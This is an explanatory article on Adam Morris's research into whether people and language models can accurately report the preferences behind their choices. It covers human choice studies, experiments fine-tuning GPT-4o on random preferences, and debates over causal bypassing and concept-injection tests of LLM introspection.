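# Adam Morris on self-interpretability: can language models report the preferences they have learned?

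## Adam Morris and his studies of how well people know their own decisions

Adam Morris is a computational cognitive scientist who builds mathematical models of how minds make decisions and fits them to behaviour. He received his PhD from Harvard in 2022 and has been a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton since then. He studies whether people's explanations of their choices describe what actually produced those choices, and he asks much the same question about large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

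The US National Institutes of Health gave Morris a fellowship to study self-reflection and its disruption in psychological disorders, which Morris (2024) described in *Self-reflective accuracy across subclinical dimensions of psychopathology*. He also reports a grant from ACX, the blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme, for his work on language models. Manifund, a site that handles charitable funding, lists $15,000 for his project "Train LLMs in honest introspection".

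Psychologists have argued for about fifty years about how well people know their own decisions, which is the human half of Morris's question. Everyone agrees that people give reasons fluently, but psychologists disagree about where the reasons come from. Introspection means knowing an internal state through access to that state. A person knows by introspection that he feels hungry, but if he concludes from his empty plate that he must have been hungry, he has made an inference that anyone else at the table could make. Privileged access is information about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. Experiments can test this part of introspection because an experimenter can recruit an observer for comparison.

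A language model can also infer its preferences as an onlooker would, if its earlier choices are in its context window. This is the limited stretch of text the model reads each time it answers, which holds the question, any instructions and the conversation so far. Developers can also change a model's habits by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. A preference learned this way can shape the model's choices with no record of it in the context window, so a model that reports the preference correctly must have drawn on something other than that text.

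### Nisbett and Wilson's challenge

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic case against introspection. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied its influence when asked directly.

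Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons usually apply a theory of what normally causes that kind of choice, rather than consulting any memory of deciding. Knit and sheerness, for example, seem like more plausible reasons to like stockings than their place on the table. Such theories are often true, so people can describe their own minds correctly without introspecting.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows shows this more clearly than the stockings do. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each fact had affected their judgements of her. For her intelligence, their reports correlated .94 with the real effects (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none), but outsiders who had only heard the five facts in summary scored .98. For how likeable,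 sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' accuracy was close to zero or below it, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report counts as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could have supplied.

The stockings are an odd test of introspection, since the pairs were identical and nobody had a reason to prefer one. Antony (2014) argued that if people confabulate, or invent reasons they sincerely believe, when they have no reason for their choice, this does not discredit introspection when they do have one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptics asked people about the causes of a decision process and treated the answers as failures to observe the process itself. Both objections are strong against the stocking study but weaker against the job applicant study, where readers had plenty of reasons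 available, though later critics disputed that study's statistics.

Nisbett and Wilson did find some accuracy in one kind of judgement. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, at least roughly, how heavily they relied on different test scores or financial indicators. Nisbett and Wilson thought these people were reciting rules they had learned in their professional training. That explanation applies much less well to someone picking a flat.

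### A hundred choices, then the reasons

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary choices of this kind in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. A multi-attribute choice is between options that differ in several features, such as homes that differ in size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A feature's attribute weight is how much it counts for the chooser and in which direction. The paper, published in *Nature Communications*, reports five studies with 1,144 US participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 served as observers.

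Each chooser saw 100 pairs of options, described in a table by nine attributes, and picked one from each pair. Two studies used hypothetical homes to rent. A third used real films, and choosers then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, so that their choices had a small consequence. The instructions told choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say that questions would follow. Afterwards, they rated how much each attribute had mattered and said whether they had used each of three common shortcuts.

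To find out what had really mattered, the researchers fitted models to the choices. The fullest model gives option A a value by adding up its attributes:

V(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + … + w₉x₉(A)

Here x is the option's position on an attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and w is the attribute weight, from −1 to 1. If homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, one of 2,000 square feet has a size value of 0.5. The model then turns the difference in value into a probability of choosing A over B:

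P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

A high β describes someone who nearly always takes the option with the higher value. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's 100 choices most probable. When the researchers tried this on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, they recovered those weights almost perfectly.

Some people decide using only one attribute. Others give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or consider which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts, alone or combined, give five alternatives to the full model, which adds up all nine attributes. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the full model, but it fitted only 40% of participants in this study, so the earlier work probably compared many people's reports with the wrong model of their decisions.

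| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Choice method reported fully correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row matters because anyone who decides on a single attribute gets a nearly perfect score just by naming it. About half the participants in the home studies decided this way, compared with 15% in the film study. Leaving them out lowers the averages only a little. A stricter check used only the three attributes each person weighted most heavily, so that nobody could score well by knowing what they had ignored. This gave correlations of .71 and .80 for homes and .42 for films.

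People were much less accurate about how they had combined the things they cared about than about what those things were. They did clearly better than chance, but nearly two thirds of those choosing homes were wrong about at least one shortcut.

Individuals' accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. To explain the differences, the researchers tried a reasoning test, an attention test and questionnaires in which people rated their own self-reflection and insight, among other measures, but none reliably predicted accuracy.

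Decision scientists underestimated how well people know their own weights. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 of them, recruited through the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean guess was .44, while the actual correlations were .80 and .86. Three guessed .80, and nobody guessed higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, with a mean guess of .32. The experts were almost exactly right about method, predicting that 36% of participants would get it fully correct.

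### Could an observer have done as well?

None of this yet meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness, because a stranger who had watched the same choices might have said the same things. The researchers therefore ran an observer comparison, which tests whether people describe their own choices better than an informed outsider does.

They paired each new participant, as an observer, with one of the original choosers. The observer saw the two options the chooser had seen, waited seven seconds, learned which one the chooser had taken, and had to press the same button. After all 100 pairs, the observer answered the same questions about weights and shortcuts, this time about the chooser. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy and choosers had not, so any effect of the bonus on the comparison would favour the observers.

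Choosers still reported their weights more accurately than observers did. Their average correlation was .17 higher for homes and .25 higher for films, so the observers averaged about .63 and .32. Choosers' reports explained twice as much of the variation in fitted weights for homes, and five times as much for films. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the right method. A correlation of .63 is high for somebody watching a stranger's clicks, so a good part of the choosers' accuracy in the home study could have come from inference. The film study, where accuracy was lower overall but the gap was wider, is better evidence for privileged access.

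That access may not be introspection, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson had anticipated. They pointed out that a man who knows he hates being slapped on the back by strangers will explain his irritation better than an observer can, by drawing on what he knows about himself and without observing any mental process. Morris and colleagues suggest that someone from Manhattan might similarly infer that she is unusually willing to give up space for location.

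The researchers looked for signs of this. If such theories run along demographic lines, observers who resemble their chooser should be more accurate, but similarity explained only 1% of the variance in observers' accuracy. People with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate either. These results count against theories that people share with others like them, and against knowledge built up through practice. They are much weaker evidence against a private belief such as "I can't stand small rooms", which someone can hold without ever having looked for a flat. The researchers acknowledge that non-introspective explanations remain possible.

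It also proposes getting around them by changing how somebody decides, in a way nobody could have guessed beforehand, and checking whether their report changes to match. This is difficult to do with a person but far easier with a language model, and Morris and other collaborators later did it by fine-tuning random preferences into GPT-4o.

The study is also limited because people do not normally see flats described as tables of nine ratings, and they may find it harder to notice an influence that nobody has labelled. The choices gave people little to be ashamed of, whereas someone choosing between job candidates might prefer not to know about a bias, or not to admit it. Participants gave all their reports after choosing. The researchers also assumed in their models that a person's weights stay fixed over 100 choices and that attributes do not interact. They argue that errors in such assumptions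 add noise and so make people look less accurate than they are. That is a reasonable defence of the modelling, but it does not address the concern that the task was unusually easy to introspect on.

### Attention and introspection training

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies could not rule out that people would succeed if someone coached them in introspection or alerted them to watch their own thinking as it happened. Morris (2025) takes up this possibility in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*.

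The title refers to a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. As Young (2024) recounts in *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?*, they asked people to count the passes in a basketball video, and many viewers failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking onto the court. The gorilla was perfectly visible; their attention was elsewhere. Morris proposes that some mental processes go unreported for the same reason, and he calls this internal inattentional blindness. On this view such a process is not sealed off by the architecture of the mind, and would become conscious if the person attended to it. (Newer work suggests that people may register something of the objects they miss. Morris's argument allows for that: an unattended thought might be dim or quickly forgotten instead of wholly unconscious.)

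Morris thinks people might be able to introspect on higher-level mental steps, but not on the computations behind depth perception. For example, someone estimating how common homicide is may recall cases and judge by how easily they come to mind. They could perhaps learn to notice themselves doing that, even if the workings of memory retrieval stay hidden.

If he is right, training people to introspect could make their self-reports more accurate, though better introspection might not be the reason for the improvement. Morris points out that much of therapy and meditation already assumes such training works. Cognitive behavioural therapists teach patients to notice automatic thoughts they had been missing, and meditation teachers describe something similar. Clients and trainees regularly report that they have become more aware of their own minds.

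This evidence is thin, and Morris acknowledges that "aggregated anecdotes do not sum to good evidence." The main rival explanation, held by some clinical researchers, is that therapy works by giving clients useful beliefs about themselves, which need not be true or come from any new access to their own minds. A client's conviction can't show which explanation is right. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) had 30 people choose which of two overlapping images to attend to, and decoded the choice from their brain activity. On a quarter of trials, the screen then showed them the wrong image as their choice. People who went along with the false feedback were more confident than people who correctly reported what they had attended to, and these confident errors tended to occur on trials where the brain signal behind the choice was weak. Insight questionnaires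 also failed to predict accuracy in Morris's own choice study, so a feeling of improved self-knowledge provides very little evidence of actual improvement.

A few laboratory results come closer. People can predict their own scores on a test of implicit attitudes, the quick evaluations they often deny having, when experimenters direct them to attend to those attitudes. People who have had long guided interviews about their experience are less prone to choice blindness, the failure to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they picked. Feedback has also made people better at telling when their perceptual judgements are right. But in each case people may simply have become better at inferring what was going on inside them, and none of these studies isolated attention as the cause.

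Morris proposes a direct test with three parts. Researchers first get people to turn their attention inward, either through general training or by directing them to a particular mental process. They then compare what people report with objective evidence of the process. If the reports have improved, the researchers must also rule out better guessing as the cause.

That last part is hard, and one of Morris's suggestions for it uses the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things they have seen repeatedly but typically deny that familiarity influenced them. The effect disappears when all the showings of an item come in one unbroken run. Hardly anyone would guess that exception, so a trained person who reported that familiarity influenced them in the ordinary case, but not in the unbroken run, would probably not be relying on a theory. Researchers could also use multi-attribute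 choice, giving choosers and observers the same attention training to see whether it helps people describe their own weights more than it helps them describe a stranger's.

Morris had not run these experiments when he published the argument, and the choice study can't replace them, because every chooser in it was told to pay attention, leaving no comparison group. Even if the experiments clearly succeeded, training might have taught people a cleverer way of monitoring themselves from the inside, such as through bodily reactions. Morris accepts that this would be difficult to tell apart from access to the decision process itself.

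## Fine-tuning experiments: can a model state preferences it was never told?

Two earlier studies had suggested that language models have information about themselves that is not in their prompts. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour. For example, a model might be given a question about whether a company should charge for software updates, with two possible answers, and have to predict whether it would pick the wealth-seeking one. The researchers fine-tuned each model on facts about its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On kinds of question that neither had been trained on, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did. Morris ran a similar observer comparison with people.

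In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as taking the riskier option, without describing the habit. Afterwards the models could describe themselves as risk-seeking.

Neither study required models to report much detail. Binder's models predicted what they would do, which is different from explaining why. Betley's models named a broad tendency, and a model choosing between "bold" and "cautious" has a fair chance of being right by luck. The studies left open whether a model could say how much each of several considerations counted in a decision.

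Dillon Plunkett, Morris, Keerthi Reddy and Jorge Morales tested this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). The title is their term for a model's ability to explain its own internal processes accurately when asked. Plunkett conceived the project and ran the experiments, and Morris helped design them and draft the paper. The experiments followed the outline of Morris's human study, except that the researchers decided what the model would prefer.

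### A hundred characters with random tastes

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. Plunkett and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to invent 100 decision-makers, each choosing one kind of thing, and lightly edited the list by hand. Each kind of thing had five attributes. Jason Bourne, for example, had to choose between central vacuum systems that differed in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration.

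For each character, the researchers drew five target weights at random between −100 and +100, so that nobody could guess the character's preferences. Jason Bourne, for example, could easily end up liking loud vacuum cleaners.

The characters helped keep the 100 kinds of choice apart. They also got around chatbots' training to deny having preferences of their own. The team has since run similar experiments in which the model chooses for itself, with similar results.

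In an invented example, Macbeth is choosing between condos. Each attribute ranges from 0 to 1, and his randomly drawn preferences are for more floor space, less daylight and less quiet.

| | Floor space | Natural light | Ceiling height | Quiet | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target weight | +80 | −40 | +20 | −60 | +10 |
| Condo A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Condo B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

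Each condo's score is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights. Condo A scores 40 − 8 + 18 − 24 + 5 = 31 and condo B scores 72 − 32 + 6 − 6 + 6 = 46, so Macbeth chooses B.

The model's training example contains only the two condos and the letter B, not the weights or the scores. One example doesn't reveal much, because B is larger, brighter and noisier than A, and any of these could be the reason for the choice. The researchers trained each model on 5,000 such choices, an average of 50 per character, and 50 choices together rule out many of the possible explanations.

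Fine-tuning does not always instil exactly what the experimenters intended. So the researchers had the models make choices after training and used logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a two-way choice, to work out the learned weights. For each attribute, the regression uses the difference between the options divided by the attribute's range:

dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

For Macbeth's floor space, the difference is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The regression then finds the five weights that best fit the choices, much as the full model did in the human study.

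The learned weights differed somewhat from the target weights, and the researchers suspect that common-sense assumptions were the reason. Most people want a larger condo, for example, and a model may still partly assume this even after training on a character who prefers small ones.

Finally, the researchers collected the reported weights in a new context window that contained none of the model's earlier choices. The prompt looked almost the same as a decision task, with the character and a pair of options, but the model had to report how heavily it had weighted each attribute "while making your decision", on a scale from −100 to 100, without stating the decision. It could answer only with five numbers, so it could not reason in writing first.

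### What a correlation of .5 looks like

In Experiment 1, the correlation between learned and reported weights was .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures cover 500 attributes, five for each of 100 characters. If the attributes are independent, the 95% intervals are roughly .47 to .60 and .43 to .56, so both correlations are well above zero and the difference between the models could easily be chance.

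To see how good that is, suppose Macbeth's training worked perfectly and the model then reports his weights like this:

| | Floor space | Natural light | Ceiling height | Quiet | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | +80 | −40 | +20 | −60 | +10 |
| Reported weight | +40 | +10 | +40 | −40 | −50 |

The correlation is about .58, a little higher than either model's. The report is right that Macbeth wants space and dislikes quiet. It gets the direction of two of the five preferences wrong, describing him as mildly liking natural light and strongly disliking storage. Someone relying on it would still predict that he chooses condo B, by 22 points to 17, but would predict the wrong choice between any two condos that differed only in natural light.

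Squaring the correlations shows that GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its learned weights, and GPT-4o-mini's for 25%. The reports therefore contain real information about random weights the models were never shown, but they are a poor guide to any single preference. In the paper, which first appeared in May 2025, the team says the models can "accurately report" their preferences. In a summary posted later that year, the team says they do so "with moderate accuracy", which is fairer.

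The models seem to have needed some self-knowledge to report their preferences this accurately. They could not have inferred them from earlier choices, because the context window held none. General knowledge of what people like in a condo would not help with random targets either. It might help a little with the learned weights, if those partly reflected common sense, so the researchers also tested models that had not received the preference training. Their correlations were .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o-mini. The .10 may reflect some common sense, but it is far below .54. The rest must have come from something that fine-tuning had left in the models' parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

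It is more debatable whether the models were describing an *internal process*. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes this line of work as testing whether models can describe features of their own output distributions, meaning patterns in the answers they tend to give. That seems to describe the measurement accurately, because the researchers inferred the learned weights entirely from choices, and many different computations inside a network could produce the same choices.

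The human study partly dealt with this problem by fitting several choice methods to each person. Plunkett and colleagues fitted only the additive model. That is reasonable when the training examples were generated by adding up weights, but it is a bigger assumption for preferences the language model already had.

### Training the models to report better

In Experiment 2, the researchers fine-tuned the models a second time, on examples of correct reports. The examples covered 50 of the characters, and the test used other characters. For example, a model might train on Macbeth's correct weights for condos and then have to report Bourne's weights for vacuum cleaners.

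The correlations rose to .74 for GPT-4o and .75 for GPT-4o-mini, which corresponds to explaining about 55% of the variation. The researchers call this introspection training because they prompt the model to introspect, but they say they do not know whether it does.

Since the weights were random, the correct answers for 50 characters contained no information about the others. The second round of training therefore could not have taught the models the other characters' preferences. It must have helped the models make better use of what they had learned in the first round.

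Part of the improvement may have come simply from learning how to use the scale. The model is asked "how heavily" it weighted each attribute, on a scale that runs down to −100, but it isn't told what a negative number means. It could reasonably take the question to be about importance and answer +80 for noise when it strongly prefers a quiet vacuum cleaner. That answer would show good knowledge of the preference but greatly lower the correlation. Training on correct reports for fifty characters would clear up the misunderstanding.

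If this happened, Experiment 1 underestimated how much information the models had about their learned weights, and Experiment 2 partly measured how well they learned to fill in the form. Comparing the absolute values of the learned and reported weights before and after training would help show how much of the gain came from learning to fill in the form.

### Preferences that nobody instilled

Experiment 3 tested native preferences, the ones a model shows in kinds of choice for which the experimenters instilled none, to address the possibility that the models had only learned to repeat information that fine-tuning had put there. The researchers wrote 100 new characters with 100 new kinds of choice, such as Jean Valjean choosing between two breakfast cereals. They estimated the weights behind the models' choices as before, and asked for reports before and after introspection training. This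 time the training used correct reports for all 100 original characters and none of the new ones.

| Correlation between reported weights and the weights inferred from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, after preference training only | .54 | .50 |
| Instilled preferences, after introspection training (held-out characters) | .74 | .75 |
| Native preferences, before introspection training | .46 | .40 |
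| Native preferences, after introspection training | .71 | .70 |

The training raised accuracy by a similar amount in both models, with a 95% interval of .21 to .35 for its overall effect.

However, a model might be able to infer its native preferences from common sense. When it picks a cereal for Jean Valjean, it presumably draws on general beliefs about what a poor man in nineteenth-century France would want. It could draw on those same beliefs when it reports the weights, without any access to how it chose. A person who had read *Les Misérables* might estimate the weights nearly as well. This test lacks the random weights that made Experiment 1 convincing, so neither the .46 nor the .71 is good evidence of privileged access.

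The rise from one to the other means the training taught the model something more general than how to recite what the experimenters had instilled, because nobody had instilled Valjean's tastes. The model might have become better at reporting its own trade-offs, or it might have become better at turning sensible guesses about a character into signed numbers, which would also raise the score.

Comparing each model's reports with the other model's choices could help separate self-knowledge from shared common sense. If GPT-4o-mini's reports described GPT-4o's cereal preferences as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, shared common sense would be the likely explanation. If each model described its own preferences better than the other model did, self-knowledge would be more plausible.

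Even a favourable result would cover only one kind of decision. The paper says the training generalises, but acknowledges that the researchers did not test it beyond multi-attribute choice. The later summary is again more cautious. It says the training "generalizes somewhat" but probably not very far yet, and that choosing between consumer goods is an artificial setting and not the most important one for a language model.

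### The missing observer

Another claim in the summary is that the models must be using "some kind of privileged self-knowledge," which the experiments don't establish. The models clearly had information that was not in their context windows. But a test of privileged access has to compare them with an observer who has the same evidence, including the 5,000 training choices. Such an observer could run a regression on Macbeth's choices between condos and recover his weights reasonably well.

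Plunkett and colleagues had no equivalent of the observers in the human study. They did not give a second model the same choices and ask it to describe the first.

A fair observer would have to learn Macbeth's choices as facts about somebody else, as the second model did in Binder's experiments. If it were fine-tuned to choose as Macbeth, it would acquire Macbeth's preferences and would then be reporting on itself. The observer would also need the same practice at reporting weights, or the comparison would favour the model that had received introspection training.

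*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* did make this kind of comparison, by training models to explain either their own computations or another model's. Models were generally better at explaining their own. This makes privileged access more plausible in general, but it doesn't show how much of the .54 or the .75 depended on it.

### Are the models as accurate as people?

Plunkett and colleagues write that the highest correlation anyone has observed between people's reported and actual weights is about .80, which is close to what the models achieved after training. The comparison is rough, partly because Morris and colleagues also found a higher human correlation of .86.

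The two studies also calculated accuracy differently. The human study calculated a correlation for each person and then averaged the results, while the model study pooled all the attributes of all the characters into one correlation. If one person rated every attribute twice as high as they should and another rated every attribute half as high, each person's correlation could still be 1, but pooling their ratings would lower the correlation.

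A regression across all participants at once in the human study gives a closer equivalent. The standardised relationship between reported and fitted weights was .65 and .74 in the two home studies and .52 in the film study. By that measure, the models were about as accurate before introspection training as people choosing films, and after training they were level with the best human result.

Excluding people who based their decisions on a single attribute lowers the human figures to .44, .58 and .43. The trained models then look better than people. However, people had to report on nine attributes rather than five and, unlike the models, hadn't seen dozens of correct reports beforehand. They might improve with such practice too.

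*Worth the Weight* made a fairer comparison by giving people and models the same task. Models and 436 people chose between homes that varied on six attributes, then reported how much weight they had placed on each. GPT-4o's reports were significantly less accurate than people's. Reports from three more advanced models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people's.

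These were native preferences, so the objection to Experiment 3 also applies here: a model that can predict what people want in a home could choose and report consistently without drawing on its own decisions. But the results suggest that GPT-4o is a poor guide to what later models can do. OpenAI has since superseded both models that Plunkett and colleagues tested, and a newer model might well start above .54 on random preferences without any introspection training.

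## Does the decision process cause the report?

A newer model could report all of Macbeth's weights correctly without introspecting. Fine-tuning might have taught it a habit of choosing noisy condos and, separately, a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes quiet", which it repeats when asked. The report would then be true even though the habit played no part in producing it.

Morris and Plunkett (2025) made this argument about a family of experiments, including their own, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Their concern is whether self-reports are grounded, meaning caused by the states they describe. A model that calls itself risk-seeking gives a grounded report only if it says so because it is risk-seeking, and would say something different if it weren't.

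### Two routes to a correct report

The usual way to test for grounding is to change something inside the model and check whether its report changes to match. Morris and Plunkett diagram two ways this match could arise. In the first, the intervention changes the model's internal state, and that state causes the report. In the second, which they call causal bypassing, the intervention still changes the state, but it makes the report correct by a separate route that doesn't pass through the state.

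In the condo example, the intervention is the training on Macbeth's choices, the state is a weight of about −60 on quiet, and the report is the number the model gives for quiet. Under both diagrams, the model will pick noisy condos and report a dislike of quiet. The diagrams differ in what the model would report if somebody could delete the preference and leave the rest of the model alone. A grounded report would move to about zero, while a report from cached self-knowledge, meaning a stored fact about how one tends to decide, would stay at −60.

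The random weights and fresh context windows in the GPT-4o study don't show whether the decision process causes the report, because a model could have stored a fact about its random weights and reported that fact in a fresh context window. Introspection training doesn't settle the question either, since it might only have made the models better at looking up such facts.

Other interventions have the same problem. If researchers put a hint in a prompt, the hint might both change the model's answer and lead the model to mention the hint, without the change in the answer causing the mention. Bypassing also happens in practice. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning to teach models to report signals such as the activity of a single neuron, and many of the reports became inaccurate when the researchers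 changed the signal directly.

Morris and Plunkett care about the difference because they want self-reports to make AI safer, and the situations that matter most for safety may be unlike anything in training. Training can't supply a stored fact for every situation. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model take risks with money and also leaves it with the stored fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model turned out to be cautious about medical treatments, it would still call itself risk-seeking, because the stored fact wouldn't change with its decisions. A grounded report would reflect the caution. Morris and Plunkett claim only that grounded reports could generalise like this in principle. A model also has to learn to read its own states, and that ability might fail in unfamiliar situations too.

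### Lindsey's concept injection

When they published the argument, Morris and Plunkett knew of only one experiment that they thought avoided the problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested Claude models by changing their activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. To get a pattern for "all caps", for example, he recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

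Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at the right layer and strength. None of the publicly released models he tested reported an injected concept in 100 trials without an injection.

Morris and Plunkett trusted a model's report that it had detected an injected thought more than its naming of that thought. A pattern for "bread" might make a model say "bread" just by pushing it to talk about bread. But neither bread nor capital letters have anything to do with the idea of receiving an injection, so Morris and Plunkett saw no way for such a pattern to make the model say "yes, I detect an injected thought" except through the altered state.

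Derek Shiller, a commenter with a background in academic philosophy, suggested one. Imagine a playwright who will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" into a play. In one scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a woman's brain and asks whether she feels anything. The playwright can have her say yes and then describe seeing an aardvark. Her "yes" is there to set up the word and doesn't depend on what anyone feels.

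An injection might work like the bet. In his essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Shiller points out that researchers extract these patterns from moments when a model is about to talk about a concept, so a pattern may contain an intention to talk about the concept as well as the concept itself. Models can also plan some way ahead when they write. A model injected with the pattern for bread might therefore answer "yes" because that lets it go on to talk about bread.

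Morris replied that he thought Shiller was right. He and Plunkett then added a correction to their post, acknowledging that even the yes-or-no part of Lindsey's test might not avoid causal bypassing.

Shiller also suggested testing this with a prompt that invites the model to talk about any concept it likes if it detects nothing. The model would then no longer need to say "yes" to bring up bread. Lindsey tried a prompt like this and told Shiller that the results hardly changed. Shiller accepted this as decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation, though he still thought some subtler effect of the injection might be turning "no" into "yes".

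Experiments on openly available models also count against the idea that models say "yes" in order to bring up the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into large Qwen and Llama models. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection 54% of the time, but it named the right concept no more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of its wrong answers, 75% were "apple". If the model had said "yes" in order to bring up the injected concept, it would have had no reason to name a different one.

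Lederman and Mahowald's results support Morris and Plunkett's doubts about naming. When the injection stopped before Qwen began its answer, Qwen named the right concept far less often, though it still detected injections. We would expect this if the injected pattern had been directly causing Qwen to produce the word.

Detection results are also hard to interpret, because an injection evidently makes Qwen more willing to agree to strange suggestions. At one setting, Qwen agreed after an injection 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" to the real question about detection more often than to either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald think part of the effect is genuine.

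Asking where an injection happened avoids some of this, since a bias towards "yes" doesn't favour any particular position. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports a test that varies the position of the injection while keeping the visible text the same. The paper identifies internal components that affect both whether the model reports an injection and which position it names.

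### Is a grounded report enough?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection takes more than a reliable causal link between an internal state and a report. They give the example of a network with a simple rule that makes it print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations become unusually large. Its reports could be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but it would not be monitoring that state in any interesting sense.

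They set two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input text alone. This is a looser definition than an observer comparison would give. The second is that the report must come from a representation of the model's own states, such as "my answer was a guess". Using an internal state isn't enough, because every layer of a language model works on what earlier layers produced. Nobody calls it introspection when a model uses an internal representation of a film review to classify the review as positive.

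Some published tests fail to show even privileged access. In one, researchers calculated labels from a model's own activations, showed the model labeled examples, and had it predict the labels for new inputs. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the inputs predicted the labels just as well.

Lindsey's test does better here, because an injection does not change the prompt. To find out what models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A model that specifically detects interference with its activations should not report an injection in these trials.

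Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also reported injections on many of the trials with the manipulative prompt. The only other answer they could give was that nothing had happened, so the researchers ran a version in which the models could also answer that the prompt was the cause. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen strongly favored answering that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result, then failed when given all three options.

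Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may only be detecting that something is unusual. That seems right for the models they tested, but they had no access to the Claude models in Lindsey's study. They also acknowledge that distinguishing an injection from a prompt is not the same as introspecting. A person can be aware of a strange thought without knowing what caused it. A model could also pass the test by detecting some sign of an injection, without representing its own states.

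They call the GPT-4o preference study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They think its controls address the first condition well but don't settle the second, because the model might be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences.

Even a grounded report might not meet that condition, and Shiller's essay describes how this could happen. A model that has learned what Spider-Man is like can use this knowledge to write both his views on justice and his answer when the Green Goblin offers him a share of the town. It doesn't need to examine its own decisions to keep the two consistent. Training on Macbeth's choices might similarly create a single representation of his tastes, which the model uses both to choose for him and to describe him. Deleting that representation would change both the choices and the reports. The reports would be grounded, but the model would be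 using its representation of Macbeth instead of observing how it decides.

### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model has one representation of Macbeth's tastes or two, but researchers can look inside open models. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the preference experiment on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the original models unchanged. None of the training involved reports of preferences.

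Models of all five sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9 between target and learned weights. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the random preferences. After tuning the training settings, the researchers compared two saved copies of this model, one from earlier in training and one from later.

| Correlation | Early copy | Late copy |
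|---|---|---|
| Choice accuracy: target and learned weights | .82 | .92 |
| Report accuracy: learned and reported weights | .25 | .83 |

The .83 isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's .54, partly because Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports for each character, which removes some of the noise. The change within the model is more informative. The model could already choose fairly well when its reports were still poor, and further training on choices alone made the reports accurate.

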